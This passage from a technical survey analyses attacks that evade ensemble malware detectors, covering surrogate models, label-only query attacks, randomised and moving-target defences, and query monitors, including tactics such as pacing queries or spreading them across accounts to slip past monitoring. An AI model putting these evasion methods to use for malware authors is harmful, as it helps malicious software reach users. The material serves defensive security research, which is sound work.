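To see whether a defender might notice the successful attack inputs, Sethi and colleagues trained a similar ensemble on the defender's original data and counted the inputs for which its agreement was 0.5 or less. Their agreement measure is the same as Smutz and Stavrou's A, so these are essentially the inputs that the ensemble would label uncertain.

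| Dataset | Low agreement, ordinary attack | Low agreement, attack filtered with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 28% | 1% |
| Mouse movements | 19% | 0.2% |
| Phishing websites | 62% | 19% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 73% | 22% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 66% | 16% |

The attacker used only labels, without seeing any votes, to work out which inputs most members would agree on. This is a problem for the uncertain outcome, which depends on successful attacks making the members disagree. But the attacker here could again choose any accepted input. An attacker who has to keep a malicious program working has fewer options and may not be able to reach the region where all the members agree.

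In May 2026, Dautartas and colleagues used a surrogate model to attack a malware ensemble. The ensemble examines which Windows functions a program lists as imports. Its four members are two random forests and two logistic regressions. One of each uses the 2,713 import features directly, and the other two use a condensed version of those features produced by a neural network. The detector takes a weighted average of the four outputs and classifies each program as malware or one of five types of benign software.

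A random forest has no useful gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network, the surrogate, to reproduce the ensemble's output. They ran the ensemble on the whole training set, about 2,660 programs, and recorded the probability it gave each of the six classes. The surrogate had an accuracy of 84.6%, almost the same as the ensemble's 85.3%. A second network then learned from the surrogate which imports to add to each malicious program, but it could not remove any.

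The table shows the share of malware that the ensemble still recognised after different numbers of additions, averaged over 20 runs.

| Imports added | Chosen by the trained network | Most common in the target type of benign software | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The ensemble's variety didn't help much, probably because all four members use the same list of imports. An added import changes the input to every member, directly or through the condensed features. Before the attack, the ensemble was also barely better than its members, each of which recognised between 86.9% and 87.9% of the malware.

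Dautartas and colleagues gave this attacker a lot of help: the feature set, representative training data and, for the surrogate, the detector's probabilities for every class. They describe the attack as grey-box and leave attackers who can only query the detector to future work. The outcome also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 additions, and each test set had only about 100 malicious programs.

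The percentages come from tests on feature vectors. In a small test on real files, Dautartas and colleagues added 50 imports to each of ten malicious programs and sent them to VirusTotal. The average number of scanners that flagged a program fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. At least 12 scanners still flagged each program. The researchers argue that their way of adding imports keeps a program working, but they don't report running the modified programs to check.

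Members that used different kinds of evidence might be harder to imitate, although Rosenberg and colleagues designed their attack for just such a detector.

### What can an attacker do with twenty queries?

An attacker who sends thousands of altered files to one service is likely to attract attention. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker only 20 queries per malicious app, and the detector returns only labels. The attacker first trains a surrogate on their own files, without any answers from the target.

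REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the program either adds something from a fixed list to the app or submits the app to the detector. It gets a large reward for evading the detector and loses a point for each addition and each failed submission. It trains on the surrogate until it has learned a policy, a general rule for choosing the next step, which it then applies to new malware and a new target. Earlier Android attacks in the study start a new search for each app, so they can't build on past successes.

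McFadden and colleagues trained seven kinds of Android detector, including a random forest, on three feature sets and two time periods. That gave 42 surrogates and 42 targets, or 1,764 combinations. The tests used only malware that all the detectors recognised before the attack.

McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT with three earlier attacks and with random additions. APG was designed for an attacker who has the whole model. The original versions of AdvDroidZero (2023) and EvadeDroid (2024) are score-based attacks, which use the target's scores. To make the comparison fair, they let all the attacks use scores from the surrogate but only labels from the target. All the attacks also chose from the same list of additions.

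| Attack | Evasion rate, forest with a matching surrogate | Evasion rate, all seven detectors with matching surrogates | Evasion rate, all combinations | Average queries, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 93.3% | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 65.8% | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 72.1% | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.9% | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random additions | 70.7% | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

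A matching surrogate has the same learning algorithm, features and time period as the target but different training files.

Without the target's scores, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid performed about as well overall as choosing additions at random. Hiding the score therefore removed most of the advantage of searches designed to use it, but random additions still evaded the average detector more than half the time when the attacker had 20 attempts. Random additions achieved almost nothing in Dautartas and colleagues' experiment, probably because of its set-up. Their attacker had one attempt with a fixed number of single imports, whereas the attacker here could keep adding material taken from benign apps and try again.

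The forest offered no special protection. It was slightly harder for REPLICANT to evade than most of the other detectors, but random additions evaded it more often than the average detector was evaded by them. The hardest detector to evade was DRMD, which is itself trained by reinforcement learning. REPLICANT evaded it 90.2% of the time with a matching surrogate, while random additions did so only 16.8% of the time.

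The results for SecSVM, a version of Drebin's SVM designed to be more robust, also bear on the idea of spreading weight across the features. Random additions evaded SecSVM 54.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the ordinary SVM. REPLICANT, which had learned what to add, evaded SecSVM 98.2% of the time and the ordinary SVM 99.1%, so the more robust design hardly hindered it.

McFadden and colleagues also measured how much the queries helped the attacker. In one version of the attack, the policy altered each app until it evaded the surrogate, and the attacker then submitted the result to the target once. In the other, the same policy could respond to the target's labels.

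| Difference between surrogate and target | One submission, prepared on the surrogate | Up to 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Training files only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Learning algorithm | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Algorithm, features and time period | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| Average over all combinations | 43.3% | 78.8% |

Labels from a few queries made up for much of what the attacker didn't know about the target. On average, the attack with queries overtook the one without them within three attempts. The difference may be smaller with a more careful transfer attacker, because this one seems to have stopped modifying the prepared apps as soon as the surrogate accepted them, whereas Demontis and colleagues advise going well past that point.

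An out-of-date target was easier to evade. REPLICANT's evasion rate was 70.0% for malware from the target's training period, 78.7% for malware from the following year and 95.4% for malware from three years later. A detector's resistance to query-based evasion therefore depends on how recently its operator retrained it as well as on its design.

McFadden and colleagues calculated all these rates from feature vectors. They knew in advance how each addition would affect the features, and chose additions that should leave the app's behaviour intact, but they didn't build and run the altered apps. This is a significant gap because Scano and colleagues found that many apps produced by earlier methods were broken. The experiment is good evidence of how few labels an attacker needs to find a promising set of additions, but weaker evidence of how many working malicious apps would get through.

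### Training on the attacks that queries find

A defender can run the same search and add its results to the training data. McFadden and colleagues did this for 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new version of REPLICANT against the current detector, with access to its scores and unlimited queries. They then retrained the detector on every successful attack. After the last round, they tested the finished detectors against a fresh white-box attacker of the same kind.

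The attacker evaded the hardened detectors 9.9% of the time on average, and the hardened random forest 1.9% of the time. When the defender trained on APG's attacks instead, REPLICANT still evaded the forest 77.4% of the time, even though APG itself succeeded only 7.8% of the time. APG tends to choose the same few additions, so the forest learned to resist those and little else. A defender who tested the forest only against APG would have greatly overestimated its security.

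The hardening slightly lowered the forest's F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month after training, from 83.3% to 81.8%. The average score across the seven detectors fell more, from 80.4% to 74.8%.

Routine updates can undo some of the benefit of hardening. McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors for three years and attacked them with label-only policies trained at the start and not updated. These policies evaded undefended detectors 93.9% of the time and hardened ones 0.4%. When the defender updated the hardened detectors each month with ordinary new apps, the evasion rate rose to 20.6%. Including new attacked examples in each update kept it at 0.8%. An attacker who retrained their policy against the updated detectors might have done better.

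The hardening also depended heavily on which additions the training covered. In another test, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against attacks that used only half of the available additions. A white-box attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one who could use the full list succeeded 91.3% of the time.

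## Can randomising, hiding or monitoring the answers restore the protection?

Defenders have tried to make a detector's answers less useful to an attacker by randomly choosing which ensemble members respond, returning labels without scores, or monitoring for sequences of queries that look like an attack.

### Drawing members at random

Suppose the detector draws one member at random for each query and returns that member's label. The earlier file, which nine of 11 members vote malicious, would then pass two times in 11 on average, although a majority vote would always flag it. An attacker who submits the unaltered file ten times has an 87% chance of getting it through at least once.

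The detector can reduce these lucky passes by drawing several members and taking a majority vote. The table shows how often the file passes as it evades more members.

| Votes, malicious to benign | All 11 members vote | One drawn | Three drawn | Five drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 2 | 0% | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| 8 to 3 | 0% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 7 to 4 | 0% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 6 to 5 | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
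| 5 to 6 | 100% | 55% | 58% | 61% |

With the full vote, the attacker sees no progress until the sixth benign vote. With random draws, every vote won makes the file pass more often, so the attacker can measure progress by submitting the same version many times and counting the passes. If the true pass rate is p, an estimate from n queries has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 2/11 and n = 400, the standard error is about 0.02. When the detector draws one member at random, winning one more member's vote raises p by about 0.09, which is easy to detect at this precision. The random draw therefore reveals the vote share that the operator was hiding by returning only labels.

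It has also increased the number of queries needed to estimate the vote share. Testing each of the 80 candidate changes 400 times takes about 32,000 queries, compared with about 80 for an attacker who sees the share directly. Testing changes in groups and dropping unpromising ones early would reduce the total.

Drawing members at random also weakens the vote-gap certificate. When all members vote, no change to three blocks can alter this file's verdict, but when only five are drawn, changing a single block can let the file pass 6% of the time.

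An operator can stop the attacker from counting passes by storing the answer for each file, or by computing the draw from the file's contents and a secret key, so that the same members always vote on identical files. But the attacker can get a new draw by changing one byte that no feature depends on. Computing the draw from the feature vector prevents this, though an attacker may still find features that hardly affect any vote, vary those, and average the answers. Fixing the draw therefore protects the vote share only if such variants are hard to make.

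Drawing one member at random catches no more of the files an attacker has already prepared, on average, than always using the member that catches the most. If the detector draws member i with probability pᵢ, and that member catches a share dᵢ of the files, the detector catches an average share of Σ pᵢdᵢ, which can't exceed the largest dᵢ. A random draw therefore helps only if the attacker would have prepared more effective files had they known which member to expect.

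### When uncertainty deters an attacker

Biggio and colleagues made this kind of argument in 2008 by weighing the value of evasion to the attacker against its cost. In their example, evasion is worth 5, and the detector uses one of two classifiers with equal probability. A small change to the file costs 3 and evades only the first classifier, while a larger change costs 6 and evades both. An attacker who knew that the first classifier was in use would make the small change, for a net gain of 2. An attacker who doesn't know which classifier is in use can expect to gain only 2.5 from the small change, less than it costs, and the larger change costs more than evasion is worth. That attacker does best to leave the file unchanged, and the detector catches it.

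The example depends on changes greatly reducing the attacker's payoff and on the attacker having only one attempt. If the small change reduced the payoff by 1, the attacker would expect a net gain of 1.5 and would make the change. Malware authors who can add harmless material automatically and submit the result as often as they like are closer to this case.

Biggio and colleagues tested randomisation with 100 sets of weights for SpamAssassin's 619 tests. They produced each set by training a linear SVM on a random sample of 1,000 emails (data bagging). The simulated attacker could lower any test's score, with a penalty equal to the reduction. The detector missed 0.97% of spam without an attack, 19.55% when the attacker knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when the attacker knew all 100 sets but not which one the detector had drawn. The false positive rate was 0.69% throughout, compared with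 0.15% for SpamAssassin's default weights, which missed 9.78% of spam without an attack.

Hiding which set was drawn nearly halved the missed spam, but this attacker could not send queries. If the detector kept using the same set, an attacker who could send queries and knew all 100 possible sets could send emails that different sets would label differently. If each answer ruled out half the remaining sets, seven answers would identify the one in use.

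### Choosing the members more carefully

Two later designs combine random draws with members that are individually harder to evade. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* presents one called AREC. Its training algorithm starts with no features and adds one at a time. At each step it picks the feature that maximises

G + λS

where G is the classifier's estimated accuracy, S is the average amount of change needed to evade it, and λ sets the balance between them. Each step produces one feature set and one member. The researchers kept only the members with more than half of all the features, because those with few features were inaccurate. For each decision, AREC draws three members and takes a majority vote.

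The main tests used the same kinds of surrogate as Zhang and colleagues' gradient-correlation experiments, and the attacker also knew how many members AREC draws. The most effective attack followed the average gradient of all the members. On PDF malware, evading AREC took almost twice as many feature changes as evading a single SVM or a feature-bagging ensemble. On ordinary spam data, only the feature-bagging ensemble was more accurate than AREC. When the attacker knew the trained parameters but not which members AREC had drawn, AREC was still clearly harder to evade on PDFs than the single SVM or the feature-bagging ensemble, but on spam it was about as hard to evade as the feature-bagging ensemble.

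These results don't isolate the effect of the draw. A single SVM trained with the same kind of feature selection was also much harder to evade on PDFs than an ordinary SVM, and the experiments don't compare AREC with a fixed vote among the same members.

AREC's feature sets are also nested, so every member includes all the features in the smallest set that AREC uses, and changing one of those features can affect all the members at once. This is the opposite of a feature partition, so the vote-gap argument gives no useful guarantee. Training is also slow, because every step tries every remaining feature. The 114 PDF keywords require 6,555 trials, each with its own training runs and simulated attacks. Drebin's 545,000 features would require about 149 billion.

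The AREC experiments did not include a query attack. The paper says an attacker might infer important features from the detector's answers, but that this would be difficult because each label comes from a new combination of members. But repeated queries would average over those combinations, as in the 11-member example.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, published in June 2026, tests its design, RESSAP, against label queries. RESSAP starts from an existing classifier and gives each feature two scores. One measures how much accuracy falls when the feature's values are shuffled between examples, and the other measures how little accuracy changes when small random noise is added to the feature. It then builds feature sets of increasing size from the highest-ranked features. The ranking is based on the sum of the two scores for half the sets, and on one score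 or the other for the rest. RESSAP trains a member on each set, with noise added to the data. For each query, it draws a third of the members and adds up their probabilities.

The attacker used multi-line search, which searches along several directions from a malicious example and repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes. The target was an SVM or a version of RESSAP. The last column gives the share of cases in which the attack needed more queries than against the SVM.

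| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | More queries than the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 94.2% | 100% | – |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| Without the random draw | 96.5% | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% | 61.4% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% | 68.3% |

Removing the random draw raised the attack's success rate by only three percentage points, so most of the improvement over the SVM came from other parts of the design. The draw had a clearer effect on the number of queries, but this may overstate its value, because multi-line search relies on consistent labels and the paper doesn't describe any adjustment for random ones. One unlucky draw can send the search into the wrong half of the interval.

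An attacker who knew about the random draw could send each query several times and use the most common answer. If an example gets its usual label 80% of the time, the majority of 15 answers will differ from that label 0.4% of the time. The attack would then need about 15 times as many queries, and more near the boundary, where the labels are less consistent.

All of this evidence comes from 600 artificial examples with ten continuous features, not from malware. The attacker could change the features freely, without having to keep a program working.

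### Moving target defences

A moving target defence changes the detector while it is in use, usually by switching between models. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, developed one for malware. StratDef begins with a pool of decision trees, random forests, SVMs and neural networks, some of them adversarially trained. The defender generates attacks of different strengths and scores each model as

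accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate

AUC is the area under the detection curve, here over all false positive rates. StratDef keeps either the five best models at each attack level or the best of each type, then assigns each a probability. One method sets the probabilities by rank, so with four models the best gets 4/10 and the worst 1/10. Another sets them by solving a game between the defender and the attacker. For each query, StratDef draws one model using these probabilities and returns its label. This takes less computation than a vote because only one model has to run.

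Rashid and Such mainly tested StratDef against attackers who had its training data but not its models and prepared their files on surrogate models. At the highest threat level, StratDef's accuracy was up to 52.6% on Drebin apps and up to 100% on Windows programs. A majority vote among the same models reached at most 30% on Drebin but over 90% on Windows. Single models with heavy adversarial training reached more than 50% on Drebin and more than 90% on Windows, so StratDef's advantage over them was small. Choosing among all the models with equal probability did worse than StratDef's planned strategies, possibly because the weaker models pulled down the average.

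The test may also overstate how well StratDef works, because Rashid and Such used the same attack datasets to develop its strategies and to evaluate it. Against the strongest attacker, the game-based strategies used at most 30% of the selected models. Sometimes they used only one, so the detector no longer switched between models.

### Attacking the moving targets

Rashid and Such (2023) tested StratDef and three other moving target defences. Like StratDef, MTDeep uses game theory to choose a model for each query. Morphence answers with its most confident model and builds new models after a set number of queries. DeepMTD makes altered copies of one neural network, flags a file if too few of them agree, and replaces the copies when the system is idle. For comparison, they also tested majority voting, a veto rule that flags a file if any model in the ensemble does, and an adversarially trained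 neural network.

The attackers saw only labels and did not know they faced a moving target. In the black-box transfer attack, they submitted ordinary files, recorded the labels, and trained four surrogates of different types on them. They sent an altered file to the target only if it evaded at least three of the four. In the query attack, they added features from benign programs to the malware until the target classified it as benign or they reached the query limit, which was at most 500. On Android, they could also remove some features. A better-informed attacker knew which features were most common in benign files and added those first.

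| Attack | Drebin | Windows | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer, highest evasion rate | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Black-box queries, average | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Black-box queries, highest | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Queries with training data, average | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |
| Queries with training data, highest | 99% | 94% | 100% |

The query averages cover all seven defences. The transfer rates include only files that had already evaded the surrogates, so they overstate the share of all malware that would evade the defences. On the two Android datasets, this transfer attack evaded most defences more than 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for earlier attacks that used one or more neural networks as surrogates.

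The attacks needed few queries. The black-box query attack evaded most defences with fewer than 100 queries on average on Android and fewer than 150 on Windows. On AndroZoo, the transfer attack evaded nearly all the moving-target defences more than 80% of the time after collecting labels for just over 100 ordinary files. StratDef was the main exception.

The MTDeep defence always settled on a single model, and DeepMTD's answers barely varied. An attacker can discover this by submitting the same file 100 times. Morphence did change its models, but Rashid and Such estimated how many queries triggered a change by submitting one file up to 10,000 times. An attacker who knows that number can finish the attack before the models change. Rashid and Such advise defenders to trigger changes by time or at random instead of by users' queries, and to assume that attackers will learn such settings.

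StratDef was the most robust moving-target defence in several tests. The black-box transfer attack evaded it less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, and the black-box query attack evaded it about 20% of the time on Drebin. The veto rule did about as well on Drebin, but its false positive rate on that dataset reached 25% in the earlier StratDef experiments. The query attack was much more successful against StratDef on AndroZoo, and Rashid and Such concluded that an attacker with the training data could evade StratDef effectively. StratDef's developers ran both studies, so this was not an independent test, and both studies changed only feature vectors.

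A single success against a random draw may be luck, so Rashid and Such also submitted each successful file 100 times. Files from the black-box query attack passed StratDef every time on Drebin, but only about 54% of the time on Windows and AndroZoo. Files that evaded the other defences kept passing them. At a 54% pass rate, an attacker who emails the file to thousands of people would still reach over half of them, but a file that has to pass five scans with independent draws would get through all five only about 5% of the time.

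### Returning less information

Returning a label without a score is the simplest way to hide the members' votes, but EvadeHC and REPLICANT succeeded with labels alone.

The uncertain outcome can undo some of this protection if the attacker sees it. In the 11-member example, nine malicious votes make the file malicious under Smutz and Stavrou's usual setting, but eight make it uncertain. An attacker who starts at nine votes and changes one therefore sees a different answer, whereas a detector that returned only malicious or benign would give the same answer as before. An operator can avoid this by giving outsiders the same response to uncertain and malicious files. The response time may still reveal the difference if uncertain files go through a slower analysis first.

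### Watching for an attack in progress

A monitored detector keeps a record of past queries and checks each new one against it. Attack queries tend to resemble one another, because each is a slightly altered version of an earlier one. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes several earlier monitors that rely on this similarity, most of them designed for other kinds of data, and how attackers can defeat them.

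A monitor from Chen and colleagues measures the average distance between a new query and the most similar earlier queries from the same account, and cancels the account if that distance is too small. An attacker can evade it by spreading similar queries over many accounts. Blacklight prevents this by comparing queries across all users, but the attacker can deliberately make the queries dissimilar. Other monitors look for queries unlike the detector's training data, but an attacker may be able to keep queries similar enough to that data to pass.

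MalProtect also pools the queries of all users, and combines several signs of an attack. These include the distances between queries, the number of features they share, and how badly an auto-encoder reconstructs them. Each measure produces a score from 0 to 1, and a trained model uses the scores to predict whether an attack is under way. If it predicts one, MalProtect acts before the malware classifier gives its answer. Rashid and Such report that MalProtect reduced the evasion rate of query attacks by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware, and that an attacker with complete knowledge of it could not achieve significant evasion. They ran these tests on their own system, and an attacker with a different strategy might do better.

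Slowing down is one such strategy. MalProtect's record holds a limited number of recent queries, and new ones replace the oldest. If the record holds 10,000 queries and the service receives a million files a day, it covers about 14 minutes of traffic. An attacker who sends one file every 15 minutes then never has two in the record at once. At that rate, the 80 queries for the label-only search would take 20 hours, and the roughly 32,000 queries for measuring each change under a random draw would take about 11 months. Monitoring and randomisation may therefore work better together than either does alone, because the random draw forces the attacker to send many more queries and the monitor makes it risky to send them quickly.

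A monitor has more difficulty with an attacker who uses queries only to train a surrogate. Those queries can be ordinary, unaltered files that need not resemble one another, like the ones that began the black-box transfer attack in the moving-target study. Rashid and Such argue in the MalProtect paper that normal query limits would make transfer attacks less practical. But their own results on AndroZoo suggest that a little over 100 labelled files can be enough for such an attack, and few services could set a limit low enough to prevent that. They do report that MalProtect gives some protection against transfer attacks.

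Honest users can also send similar queries. A software company that scans every build of its product will submit many nearly identical files, so a strict monitor may flag legitimate customers.

### Making queries expensive

A limit on queries per account slows an attacker less the more accounts the attacker has. With a limit of ten a day, the 80-query search takes eight days from one account or one day from eight. The 32,000-query search takes nearly nine years from one account but about a month from 100. REPLICANT averaged 7.4 queries per app, so many of its attacks could each finish within a day from one account.

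Some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) pointed out that a query the detector flags may expose the attacker. Such a query gives the operator a reason to close the account and leaves analysts a copy of the malware to examine.

In the 11-member example, this greatly favours the attacker who works backwards from the heavily changed version. Undoing any of the 76 useless changes leaves the label benign, so the detector flags only the four versions in which the attacker undoes a useful change. An attacker who sees the vote share and adds changes one at a time, in random order, sends about 64 flagged versions before the label flips. If the attacker loses an account with every flag, the label-only search loses about one-sixteenth as many accounts, although it takes slightly more queries. An operator who counts only flagged files may therefore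 miss the label-only search.

### An attacker with a copy of the product

Monitoring and query limits work only if the queries reach the operator. They have no effect on an attacker who tests files offline against an installed antivirus program. The attacker then has to expose only the finished file to a monitored detector.

An attacker who extracts the members from the program can run each one separately and see every vote, so hiding the scores no longer helps. The attacker also doesn't need to estimate the vote share from repeated draws. A fresh random draw on someone else's computer is still unpredictable, but the attacker can keep changing the file until nearly every member accepts it, so that the draw hardly matters.

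Keeping the members on the operator's server prevents this, as long as the program can't return a verdict without contacting the server. Customers then have to send the operator their files or features extracted from them, and can't get those verdicts offline. An attacker could still develop the file on a surrogate and submit only the result, leaving no sequence of queries for a monitor to detect.
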